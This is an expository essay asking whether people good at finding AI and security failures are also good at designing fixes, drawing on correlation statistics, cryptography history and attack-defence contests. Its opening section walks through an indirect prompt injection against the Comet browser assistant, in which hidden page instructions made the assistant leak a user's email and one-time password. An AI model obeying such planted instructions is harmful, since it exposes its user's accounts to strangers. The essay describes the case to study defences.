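# Does skill at finding AI failure modes predict skill at designing fixes for them?

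## What is being asked, and how it could be measured

AI companies, governments and universities employ people to find out how AI systems fail. Some attack a system and record what breaks. Others work on paper, trying to foresee how the system might misbehave or who might misuse it. When these people find a problem, colleagues tend to ask them how to fix it. But finding a failure and designing a fix are different tasks, and a person could be good at one and only average at the other.

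Finding skill is the ability to discover or foresee ways a system can fail. Fixing skill is the ability to design a change that removes a failure, withstands further attack and keeps the system useful. Without the last condition, a chatbot that refuses every request would count as fixed, because it gives no harmful answers.

### One failure, from discovery to repair

Work on a failure has five steps: noticing it, reproducing it, finding its cause, designing a fix and testing the fix. A case from 2025 has dated records of all five. Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant that can open pages and act for the user. Brave, which makes a competing browser, was building a similar assistant and looked at Comet for comparison. Brave noticed that when a user asked for a summary of a web page, Comet's assistant would also carry out instructions that a stranger had planted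 in the page (Chaikin and Sahib, *Agentic Browser Security*). Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection.

To reproduce the failure, the Brave researchers hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, opened the page and clicked the button to summarize it. With no further action from the user, the assistant copied the email address from the user's Perplexity account and requested a one-time password. It then read the password in the user's Gmail account, which was already logged in, and posted the email address and password in a reply to the Reddit comment. An attacker who read the reply could take over the Perplexity account.

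The cause was that the Comet browser passed part of the page to the language model without separating the page's text from the user's request. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that this problem is general, because a model receives a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it works on) and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens are instructions.

Chaikin and Sahib proposed that the browser keep the user's instructions apart from page content, check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for, require the user's confirmation before anything sensitive, and isolate the assistant's browsing from ordinary browsing. Perplexity put in an initial fix on July 27, two days after Brave's report. Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that Perplexity had fixed the vulnerability, but further testing after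 Brave published its account on August 20 showed that it had not, and Brave reported the problem again.

Noticing and reproducing a failure draw on finding skill, while designing and testing a fix draw on fixing skill. Diagnosing the cause falls between the two. An attacker can often get by with a partial account of the cause. The people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of how and why people attack language models, had to make sense of the models from their outputs because they couldn't see inside them. Someone designing a fix needs to understand the cause well enough to tell whether a change removes it or only blocks the reported example. Where a study places diagnosis will therefore affect its result. Finding and fixing will probably look more closely related if diagnosis counts toward the finding score than if the finding test requires only a working demonstration.

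The Comet case gives little evidence of how good the Brave researchers are at designing fixes, since Perplexity wrote the fixes and Brave's proposals came without test results. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's personal website, claims that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Adoption suggests that the advice was credible but doesn't show that it worked. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got both Atlas and Comet past their guardrails in June 2026.

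That is also weak evidence against the advice. Rijo thinks no fix for prompt injection exists, and The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Brave's own assistant faces similar problems. A person's record at fixing failures depends partly on which ones they encountered, so a fair comparison has to give everyone the same failures.

### Red teams, threat models and mitigations

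A failure mode is a specific way a system can behave wrongly or harmfully, such as carrying out a stranger's hidden instructions. A red team is a group of people or AI systems whose job is to make a system fail so that its owners learn its weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the developers, but does not include fixing them.

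People use the term "red-teaming" more loosely than the glossary suggests. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported exercises and the research literature, and found no consensus on what red-teaming covers or how to judge its success. Their list of questions for anyone planning an exercise includes separate items on who sits on the red team, who implements the mitigation, and how to evaluate whether the mitigation works. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, likewise treat follow-up as separate work that includes tracking the issues, implementing mitigations and verifying that the fixes have not introduced new problems.

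A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. For Comet, it might describe a stranger who has no access to the user's computer but can reach the user's accounts through the assistant by posting a comment on a page the user will visit. NIST's definition of *threat modeling* covers both the attack and defence sides of a system, so a threat modeller may have thought about defences in a way that a red-teamer never had to.

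A mitigation, or fix, is a change to a model, system or procedure that prevents a failure or limits its harm. Conventional computer security has corresponding terms. A vulnerability is a security flaw, an exploit is a working demonstration that someone can abuse it, and a patch is the code change that removes it.

### What a correlation tells

The usual measure of whether two skills go together is the correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together in a group. If each person's two scores are plotted as a point, r is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, -1 when they fall exactly on a descending one, and 0 when the scores have no linear relation. For example, five imaginary researchers might each spend a month looking for failures and another month designing fixes, which attackers then try to break.

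| Researcher | Failures found | Distance from average (6) | Fixes that held | Distance from average (3) | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | -4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | -2 | 1 | -2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 | -1 | -2 |
| E | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

A product is positive when a researcher is above both averages or below both, and the products add up to 10. The squared distances add up to 40 for finding and 10 for fixing. To put the sum of the products on a scale from -1 to 1, we divide it by the square root of 40 × 10, which is 20, so r = 10/20 = 0.5.

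In much of psychology that would count as a strong relation, but predictions based on it would still often be wrong. The best finder is also the best fixer, but D, who is second at finding, is fourth at fixing. Choosing the better finder in each of the ten possible pairs would identify the better fixer seven times, compared with five on average for a coin toss.

Two properties of r are easy to forget. It is symmetric: exchange the finding and fixing scores and the answer is still 0.5, so the number carries no information about which skill comes first. It also does not show cause. If C and E had simply worked with these systems for longer than the others, experience could have raised both of their scores without either skill helping the other. (Selecting participants for one of the skills, or using unreliable tests, can also shift r, usually towards zero.)

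### Correlation, transfer and information

Whether good finders tend to be good fixers is a question about correlation. It is easily confused with the question of transfer, which is whether training in one skill improves another, such as whether a year on a red team makes an engineer better at designing defences. If that year improved everyone's fixing by the same amount, transfer would be real, but the correlation would not change because everyone's distance from the average would stay the same. The correlation could also be high because some people are good at most technical work, even if months of attacking added nothing to their skill at fixing. An employer choosing between candidates needs to know the correlation. Deciding whether to rotate staff through the red team requires evidence of transfer, which can come only from comparing similar people with and without the practice.

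The question could also be about information, meaning whether a finder's report helps someone else fix the failure. This depends little on whether the finder can design a fix. Perplexity's engineers released a first fix two days after Brave wrote to them, and they would have had the same facts even if nobody at Brave could have designed a defence.

The online game Tensor Trust offers some evidence on this point. Its players guarded a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. The designers showed players every attack against their accounts, partly so that players could test new defences against old attacks (*Tensor Trust*, 2023). *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined all 563,349 attack records. When owners of breached accounts returned within a week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases.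 After these changes, attacks of the same family succeeded less often, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

That fits the idea that a good report helps with repair, though the study was observational. The players who returned to fix a defence were presumably keener, and there was no comparison group without access to the attack texts, so the texts alone may not account for the improvement. Within a week, players also reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them to attack someone else.

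### What an ideal study would look like

A direct test of the correlation would give the same people both tasks. For example, a hundred AI safety researchers could each spend a fixed number of hours finding failures in one set of AI systems, and the same number designing fixes for known failures in a different set. The sets have to differ because someone who has just broken a system knows things about it that could help them fix it, and the correlation would then partly reflect that knowledge rather than skill. Half the group would start with finding and half with fixing, so that fatigue or practice did not favour one task.

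Scoring the finding task is harder than counting reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's findings can depend on its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, among other things, so these would have to be the same for every participant. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human red-teamers tend to be specific to a domain and to rely on what the participants already know. A chemist might excel at eliciting dangerous chemistry but do poorly on browser security, so the test needs to cover several kinds of failure. Judges who do not know who wrote each report would then score each distinct failure by its seriousness.

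Testing the fixes requires fresh attackers, people who neither designed the fix nor took part in the study. Designers who test their own work are likely to miss the same problems they missed when designing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly argues that keeping the red team separate from the people who develop mitigations reduces the risk of shared blind spots. It also suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the mitigations, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the red team.

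Each fix would need to be tested by more than one attacker. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), which describes an early contest, notes that a defence may look good only because nobody has tried the right attack, and that an attack may look strong only because the researcher implemented the opposing defence badly. The contest therefore ran every attack against every defence. A separate check on ordinary tasks would catch fixes that work by making the system useless.

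By the standard calculation, a study needs about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true r of 0.3 from zero, and about 29 if the true r is 0.5. With five participants, as in the table above, an observed r of 0.5 is compatible with a true r anywhere from roughly -0.7 to 0.96.

Two additions would let the same study address the other questions. To test transfer, the organisers could randomly assign some participants to several weeks of practice at finding failures and the rest to equal time on unrelated work, then compare how well the two groups design fixes. To test the effect of information, they could give some fixers a full report of the failure and tell others only that it exists.

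Parts of this design already exist. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that scored attack and defence separately. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses paired attack and repair tasks, but tests AI systems instead of people.

### An old question without a direct answer

Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised a version of this question in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) but left it open. Under red-teaming, in a list of topics for further research, they asked what skills it takes to undermine AI systems, how those skills are distributed, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to develop and deploy such systems. Developing and deploying a system is a broader job than fixing its failures. They also had a different purpose, which was to inform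 threat models. If the overlap is large, the people most able to attack AI systems are largely the people who could build them.

The question still appears to be open. Four searches of the main preprint server for machine-learning research found no study that scored the same AI safety researchers on both finding failure modes and fixing them. The searches could have missed work published only elsewhere, and would have missed anything companies keep private.

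The closest study found is about how red-teamers work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or closely related work, more than half of them with under a year's experience. Several of the interviewees' organisations did not separate attack from defence. One safety researcher described simulating attacks, analysing the results and sending suggested improvements to other departments. An engineer who also did red-teaming was on a team that divided up simulated attacks among its members each day, then identified where and how to fix the problems.

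Ren and colleagues scored neither skill, and suggesting an improvement is much easier than designing one that keeps working. Employers whose jobs combine finding failures and fixing them may still have some of the data needed to test for a correlation, if they record who reported each failure, who designed the change and whether it lasted. These records would allow only a rough comparison, since no two employees would have faced the same failures.

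## Why the two skills might go together or come apart

No one has directly measured how the two skills correlate in AI safety researchers. The correlation we should expect depends on how much the two tasks have in common and on which people a study includes.

### What the tasks have in common

Both tasks need an accurate model of how the system works. To find the flaw in Comet, someone had to notice that text on a web page could act as a command, and anyone designing a fix had to start from the same fact. In *Security is Mathematics* (2008), the programmer Colin Percival says that when he writes code that has to be secure, he thinks through how he would prove it correct. This makes him consider rare events such as a huge input, a corrupted file or a connection that closes at the wrong moment, which he believes cause most security problems. Attackers look for the same events, so someone good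 at finding flaws should have an advantage in designing fixes.

General ability would also link the two skills. People who do well on one mentally demanding task tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in schoolchildren's marks in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in most sets of mental tests. If general ability correlates at 0.6 with both finding and fixing, and the two skills share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

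A study that found r = 0.36 would therefore be weak evidence that breaking systems gives people special insight into repairing them. With these numbers, an employer could predict fixing skill better from a reasoning test (r = 0.6) than from a record of failures found (r = 0.36). If the study found r = 0.5 instead, the correlation after adjusting for general ability would be (0.5 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.22, which would reflect everything else the skills share.

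### Schneier's advice to cipher designers

The best-known argument that designers should first learn to attack comes from cryptography. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Bruce Schneier, who designed the Blowfish and Twofish ciphers, addressed a memo to amateur cipher designers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (1998). He told them to start by breaking ciphers that others had already broken, then to break new ones and publish the results, and only then to design their own.

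Schneier's main reason was that anyone can create a cipher they can't break themselves. The inventor's failure to break it is informative only if the inventor is good at breaking ciphers. In a later blog post, *Schneier's Law*, he applied this to security systems in general, advising readers to ask what a person has broken when that person says a system is secure.

The memo also suggests that finding flaws is a large part of fixing them, because the designer has to keep attacking each new version. Schneier's team spent over 1,000 hours analysing Twofish, including breaking simplified versions of it. He wrote that anyone could have designed something like it, and he thought the cipher's strength came from the analysis. He also describes an amateur who lacked the skill to attack his own cipher and kept taking it to a cryptographer, who broke it, waited for the amateur to change it and broke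 it again. Eventually the cryptographer put three envelopes on the table, each containing an attack, and told the amateur to read one and discover the other two before coming back, but he never came back.

Schneier is inconsistent about whether designing a good cipher requires experience breaking them. He wrote in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000) that "only an experienced cryptanalyst can design a good cipher", but its conclusion also makes the weaker claim that someone who has broken ciphers is much more likely to invent a secure one than someone who has skimmed the literature. He also concedes in the 1998 memo that amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers, which refutes the strict claim. He never says that experience breaking ciphers is sufficient, and he holds that even the best cryptographer's cipher needs years of analysis by other people.

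His comparison is not a fair test of the weaker claim, which is about probability. The people who had broken ciphers had also studied the literature properly, so study could explain their better designs. A fair test would compare designers who knew the literature equally well but differed in how much experience they had breaking ciphers.

His advice is also partly about reputation. Cryptographers have too little time to examine every new cipher, so they choose those whose inventors have a track record. This is sensible, but a secure cipher from an unknown designer may get no scrutiny, and then nobody learns that it was secure. Cryptographers' impressions could therefore overstate the link between the two skills, and their career records are a better test.

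When hiring, it matters whether skill at finding failures is necessary or sufficient for skill at fixing them, and this can't be determined from the correlation coefficient r. Here are 100 imaginary engineers for whom it is necessary but not sufficient.

| | Good at fixing | Not good at fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Good at finding | 20 | 30 |
| Not good at finding | 0 | 50 |

If each person scores 1 or 0 on each skill, r is 0.5. An employer who picks a good finder at random has a 40% chance of getting a good fixer, compared with 20% when picking from the whole group. If the two labels were swapped, every good finder would be a good fixer, but r would still be 0.5 because it is symmetric. A study of the question should therefore publish the full table or scatter plot along with the coefficient.

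It's also unclear how far advice about ciphers applies to other work. A cipher has a narrow job, and checking that it still scrambles and unscrambles messages is easy. In a 1999 essay on how to become a cryptographer, Schneier distinguished cryptographers, who design and break ciphers, from security engineers, who build products with them. Most people who design mitigations for AI systems do work more like the engineer's. *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier, 1997) recommended practice at both making and breaking systems to address the mistakes engineers make.

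### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier makes a broader version of the argument. He contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. He once opened an ant farm with a friend and found a card to mail to the company for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address on the card. He believes the habit of thinking about how to make things fail is harder to teach than technical knowledge, and he wants designers to learn it.

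This essay gives some support to both sides. If designers build insecure systems because they never ask how someone might abuse them, getting better at finding flaws would make them better designers. But if making things work is a separate habit, a person could be excellent at one skill and poor at the other. Emmett Shear, a programmer who ran his own company, commented under the essay that he did both kinds of work but couldn't do them on the same day. That suggests the two ways of thinking interfere with each other, though he evidently had some skill at both.

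Other readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, agreed but said that engineers mostly ask what a flood, a lightning strike or an excessive load would do, whereas security professionals ask what an intelligent person could do on purpose. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that accidents rarely push a system into its strangest states, but an attacker searches for those states and may look where the designer never imagined. Experience with ordinary breakdowns is therefore poor preparation for designing a fix that people will try to defeat.

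Percival accepted that the mindset exists but thought university mathematics departments had taught it for centuries. In his second-year analysis course, a proof that missed one case was wrong. If he is right, the same training could improve both finding failures and designing fixes, and the two skills would correlate even among people who had never attacked anything.

There is little evidence about the security mindset itself. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals for *The security mindset* because the term had no common definition and researchers knew little about how the mindset develops or what effects it has. Employers who recruit for it rely mostly on professionals' belief that it helps.

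### One attack against every attack

The main reason to expect to find one skill without the other is that a finder can succeed with one attack, while a fix has to hold against all attacks. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a file server.

Suppose a server lets people download files from a shared folder. Each type of request, such as a download, preview or thumbnail, has its own handler, a piece of code that takes the file name from the request and adds it to the folder's location without checking it. On most systems "../" means "go up one folder", so a request for "../../passwords.txt" may return a file from outside the shared folder. If 20 handlers contain this mistake, a defender working through the code has to repair all of them, while an attacker needs only one.

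The results below hold if a person has the same chance of spotting the mistake in each handler and the handlers are independent.

| Chance of spotting the mistake in one handler | Chance of spotting at least one of 20 | Chance of spotting all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | almost zero |
| 50% | over 99.9% | about one in a million |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 82% |

In this example, the same ability determines whether someone finds an attack and whether they complete the repair, but a test that requires only one working attack barely distinguishes the four people. Three of them would almost certainly pass, though their chances of a complete repair range from one in a million to 82%. Attack and repair scores could therefore correlate weakly because the attack test was too easy, even if the underlying skill were identical. A test that asked people to find every unsafe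 handler would predict repair much better.

Even after a programmer finds every handler, each repair has to work. An inexperienced programmer might delete "../" wherever it appears in a request. An attacker can then send "....//", and deleting the "../" in the middle leaves "../" behind. Turning off downloads would stop the attack but make the file server useless.

A better designer might instead give the server permission to read only the shared folder, so that the operating system blocks requests for any other file, whichever handler passes them on. This is often less work than finding and repairing all 20 handlers, but it requires knowing what the operating system can enforce, and someone could break many file servers without learning that.

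Good design can reduce the attacker's advantage. With several independent layers of defence, an attacker has to get past every one, so if three layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. The attacker's advantage also varies by field. In an essay collected under *Entries Tagged "security mindset"* on his website, Schneier says that the mathematics of cryptography favours the defender and that computer and network security are more balanced.

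Even a small defence can be hard to get right. In a classroom exercise described in *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* (Cappos and Weiss, 2014), students wrote a program to stop anyone from putting the letters MZ at the start of a file. The program had to allow all other writing and could not re-read the file each time. An obvious check for "MZ" fails if the attacker writes Z in the second position and then M in the first. Students then attacked each other's programs and found flaws in about 80% of them. Most instructors who tried the assignment also made errors.

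Cappos and Weiss think that defenders benefit from knowing more attacks, and that students need experience in both attacking and defending. A program failed if anyone in the class beat it, so their figure of 80% does not mean that the typical student was a strong attacker. If each of 30 classmates had an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw in a program, 79% of programs would fail.

### Knowing whether it worked

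It is easier to verify that an attack worked than that a fix did. An attacker who obtains a file from outside the shared folder knows at once that the attack worked, and can prove it by producing the file. A defender who sees last week's attack fail cannot tell from that alone whether the fix is sound or is just a filter that the next attacker will get around.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure, because a break-in is visible, but can never show that it is secure, because that is a claim about an open-ended future. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't prove the password safe, but it also doesn't refute someone who calls it unsafe, since a theft could happen tomorrow.

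He concludes that new evidence can justify adding a precaution but never removing one, so precautions accumulate. A red-teamer who recommends another safeguard can point to an attack, while a colleague who thinks the safeguard is unnecessary has nothing comparable to show. Someone designing a fix has to decide which precautions to leave out, and a career spent finding attacks gives little practice at that.

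Mathematical proof helps only in part. In the US government's competition for a new encryption standard, the designers of one entry, DFC, proved that one of its components resisted certain attacks under a particular mathematical model. According to the *Status Report on the First Round* of the competition, other researchers then applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers acknowledged that such proofs did not guarantee security outside the conditions they covered.

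Defenders depend on people trying to prove them wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares this to Karl Popper's view of science, in which theories improve when someone finds a counterexample. Designers who are good at finding failures can produce counterexamples themselves before releasing a fix, and others can ask a colleague to do it. A team that designs fixes could therefore need someone skilled at finding failures without needing every member to have that skill.

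The difference in feedback probably also affects how well people learn each skill. An attacker can try an idea, see the result within minutes and try another. A designer may hear nothing for a year and not know whether the fix was good or nobody had tested it. If this difference does affect learning, experience should improve finding failures more reliably than designing fixes, and people with long records of finding failures may be less reliable judges of fixes than their records suggest.

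### Costs, users and maintenance

A fix also has to suit the people who use the system and those who pay for it. Schneier's 1997 essay describes users who choose bad passwords, give friends their keys and bypass any security measure that gets in the way of their work. He also observes that cash and cheques have survived despite fraud because their convenience outweighs the losses. To decide how much protection is worth having, a designer needs information about users and budgets that an outside attacker can do without.

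In the file server example, suppose one customer keeps old files on a second disk and reaches them through a link in the shared folder. Restricting the server to the shared folder would stop the attack but also cut that customer off from the old files. The designer has to find out about the customer and make an exception that doesn't reopen the hole. The fix should also still work next year, when another programmer who may not have heard of the original problem adds a twenty-first handler.

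Employers often divide the work so that few people practise both finding and fixing problems. According to earlier interviews with security experts, cited in *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021), auditing was separate from software development, and developers had to fix what the auditors found. Auditors in such companies get better at finding problems, while developers learn the code and its users. That would lower the correlation between the two skills even if both groups started with the same aptitudes.

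### How a real correlation can shrink or change sign

The correlation measured in a study depends on who took part and how good the tests were, as well as on how the two skills are related.

Range restriction is the change in a correlation when a study includes only people already selected for a skill. Red teams hire people who are good at finding failures, so their members differ less in finding skill than the general run of engineers. If *u* is the spread of finding skill after selection divided by the spread before it, the correlation in the selected group is

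*r*(selected) = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If the correlation between finding and fixing skill is 0.5 among all engineers, and selection halves the spread of finding skill, the correlation among those selected is 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28. Hiring the top quarter of applicants by finding skill roughly halves the spread if scores follow a bell curve. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter at every level of finding skill. Selection doesn't change the line or the scatter, but it reduces the variation in finding skill, which then accounts for about 8% of the variance in fixing skill instead of 25%.

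Measurement error shrinks the correlation further. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not luck. A month of red-teaming could easily have low reliability, since much depends on which system a person gets and whether an early idea works. Reliability affects the correlation as follows:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

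With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the study would observe 0.6 × √0.2, or about 0.27.

The two effects can occur together. If the correlation is 0.6 in the general population, halving the spread of finding skill reduces it to 0.35. If the tests have those same reliabilities within the selected group, the measured correlation would then fall to about 0.16. A study would need more than 300 red-teamers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from zero.

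Selection can also make unrelated skills look negatively correlated, an effect called Berkson's paradox. Suppose 25 applicants have every combination of scores from 1 to 5 on finding and on fixing, so that r is zero. If a company hires everyone whose two scores add up to at least 8, the six recruits have finding and fixing scores of 3 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5. Among them, r is −0.5, because applicants who were weak at one skill got in only if they were strong at the other, and those who were weak at both were rejected.

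Selection in hiring could explain why people who work in security often see breaking and creating things as separate talents. One commenter under Schneier's 2008 essay wrote that some people are good at one and some at the other, and that they had not met the rare people who could do both. This may well be true of the commenter's colleagues, but it is weak evidence about applicants in general, because employers had already chosen those colleagues for being good at something.

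### What each side should expect to see

If skill at finding flaws is specifically linked to skill at fixing them, good finders should design better fixes than other people of the same general ability and experience, even for systems they have never attacked. The correlation should also be stronger when people are tested on finding every flaw instead of one. If Schneier's strict claim is right, almost nobody who is poor at finding flaws will be good at fixing them, though many good finders may still be poor fixers.

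If the two skills are mostly separate, the correlation between them should be no higher than general ability can explain. Good finders' fixes might resist attack better than other people's but work less well, cost more and be harder to maintain. A study that counts only the attacks a fix withstands will therefore be biased towards finding a link, because it leaves out the tasks for which finding failures gives the least preparation.

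A low correlation between the two skills among working red-teamers would not rule out a strong link, because selection into the job and unreliable tests could lower it. A high correlation would be stronger evidence of a link, provided the finding and fixing tasks used different systems and the study controlled for general ability.

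## Contests in which the same people attack and defend

Some contests come close to a direct test, because an entrant can both defend a system and attack other people's. Their organisers mostly wanted to train people or compare methods, and many of them scored teams instead of individuals. But several published enough to check whether the best attackers were also the best defenders. (The US defence research agency DARPA also scored both tasks in its AI Cyber Challenge, but the entrants there were automated systems.)

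### A security class in New York

Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015), in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, analysed an assignment that 75 students at New York University completed in 2013, from the same course materials as the exercise about the letters MZ. The instructors gave each student a short program that controlled access to a file poorly, and a week to write a better one. The new program had to enforce separate permissions for reading the file, overwriting its contents and adding to the end of it, without blocking anything the user had permission to do. This task is closer to fixing than most contest tasks, since the students began with a faulty defence and had to keep the file usable.

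In the second week, each student received all the class's programs and wrote attacks on them. Of the 75 defence programs, 61 worked properly. Hooshangi and colleagues also threw out any attack that gave a wrong result on a correct program written by the instructor, which left 325 attack files from 68 students. Running every remaining file against every working program took 19,825 trials.

A student's attack score was the share of the 61 programs that at least one of the student's files broke. The defence score was the share of the 68 attackers who failed to break the student's program. For example, a student who broke 40 programs and whose own program withstood 51 attackers would score 66% for attack and 75% for defence.

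Attack scores ran from 23% to 92%. Students who wrote good defences usually wrote good attacks as well, but many good attackers had written poor defences. Hooshangi and colleagues concluded that skill at defence indicates skill at attack, but not the reverse. They published a scatter plot of the two scores but no correlation coefficient for them. The r of 0.63 in the paper is the correlation between attack scores and the number of attack files each student submitted.

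A common flaw helps explain the result. Some programs assumed that only one file would be open at a time, and an attack that opened several files broke many of them. An attacker could score highly with that one idea, and for most students a single attack file accounted for nearly all the programs they broke. A defender with the same idea could fix that flaw but still had to find the others.

Students whose attacks broke their own programs had usually written very poor programs, and their attacks were also the weakest in the class. This is partly automatic, because almost any attack will break a bad enough program. These students had also read their classmates' programs before attacking, which may have shown them what was wrong with their own. It is evidently much easier to point out a flaw in your own work a week later than to avoid it when doing the work.

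### Why the result looks one-sided

If "indicates" means correlation, the conclusion can't be right as stated, because r is the same in both directions. But the percentages can differ greatly between directions, as in this invented class of 68 students.

| | Attacks well | Attacks poorly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends well | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Defends poorly | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Total | 39 | 29 | 68 |

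Nine of the ten good defenders attack well, as do 30 of the 58 others. Only 9 of the 39 good attackers (23%) defend well. The link between the two skills would look strong to someone who saw only the first figure and weak to someone who saw only the last. The correlation is 0.27.

The percentages differ because the class has many good attackers and few good defenders. If the standard for attacking were strict enough that only ten students met it, the two percentages would be equal, because each would be the same number of students out of ten.

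Only one of the 29 students who attack poorly defends well (3%), compared with 23% of those who attack well. A good attacker is therefore nearly seven times as likely as a poor one to defend well. But more than three-quarters of good attackers don't defend well, so an employer who needs one good designer of fixes would be unwise to choose by attacking skill.

The real class may have looked different, and its design makes the link between the two skills hard to interpret. Students attacked programs written for the same task they had just worked on, so anyone who had understood that task well in the first week had an advantage in the second. That could explain why good defenders attacked well, even if the two skills have little in common. The researchers also did not measure general programming ability.

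On the other hand, the scatter plot leaves out the 14 students whose defence programs did not work. Somewhere between 54 and 61 students had both scores, and leaving out the weakest defenders probably reduced the correlation. Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that teachers should emphasise defence more. That advice depends on skill transferring between defence and attack, and they acknowledge that their results do not prove causation.

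### Build It, Break It, Fix It

In a larger set of contests, people who had built something were also better at attacking. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) describes three contests held in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. Most entrants were completing a series of online security courses, and on average they had been programming for nine or ten years. The task was to build a tamper-proof log for an art gallery in one contest, a cash machine and the bank's side of its communications in another, and a database with separate permissions for each user in the third.

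Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. Teams first built the software, which qualified if it passed the organisers' tests of correct behaviour. In the second phase, teams read each other's code and submitted test cases that demonstrated bugs. A security bug was worth four times as much as an ordinary one. In the last phase, the builders could fix the bugs other teams had found.

Of the 141 teams that took part in breaking, 115 had qualified as builders, 18 had tried to qualify and failed, and eight had not tried. Parker and colleagues estimated that the qualified builders found about four more security bugs than other teams, after adjusting for team size and contest. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.13 to 7.92. Each extra team member was associated with about 1.2 more security bugs, so the estimated difference for qualified builders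 was roughly the same as that for three extra members.

The total score for breaking also counted ordinary bugs. Qualified builders scored about 1,260 points higher on it, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval −316 to 2,836). Even the result for security bugs is less certain than it looks, because the researchers tried every combination of their chosen factors and kept the model that best balanced fit against simplicity. Choosing a model this way tends to overstate how reliable the remaining factors are.

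In these results, building predicts finding, but an employer of red-teamers wants to know whether finding predicts fixing. Testing that would require checking whether the teams that found the most bugs had also written the most secure programs, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. It can't be inferred from the reported results either, because a team could qualify as a builder with a working program that had serious security holes.

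The comparison group is also a problem, because most of the 26 teams that had not qualified had tried to write the program and failed. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that general programming ability might therefore explain some of the difference. They also start from the view that nobody should assume good breakers will be good builders, and their results don't contradict it.

The paper does give evidence about what made a program secure. The odds that someone found a security bug were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++ as for programs in statically typed languages such as Java, which prevent many memory errors. Successful teams used well-known encryption libraries instead of writing their own. One team sent all messages between its cash machine and bank over a standard encrypted connection, so an attacker would have had to break OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies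 on. The best database teams put all their permission checks in one function.

A programmer can learn to make these choices without ever breaking a system. They might learn why the choices matter by attacking systems, or from a good textbook or an experienced colleague.

Many teams skipped the repair phase, which should have been the most useful part for measuring fixing skill. A builder got points back only if a fix showed that several bug reports described the same defect, and teams with no chance of a prize had little reason to fix their bugs. Across the three contests, fixes addressed 24%, 39% and 45% of the bug reports the organisers had accepted. For the third contest, Parker and colleagues offered prizes further down the ranking, but this did not get more teams to take part. In a sample of teams from that contest, 38% fixed every flaw and 38% fixed none.

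A team that fixed nothing may have been unable to, or may have stopped trying. The researchers therefore gave up using the scores from this phase to judge code quality. The contest also ended after the repairs, so nobody attacked the repaired programs, and a fix that blocked only the reported example could have passed.

### Why teams left flaws in place

Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the How and the Why*, changed the rules to give teams a stronger reason to repair their code. They ran the contest as a three-week undergraduate course in which 14 teams built a smart home controller. The teams then attacked and repaired code at the same time, and a team lost points for every 24 hours that a known flaw stayed open. The students also had to explain in writing what they were changing and why.

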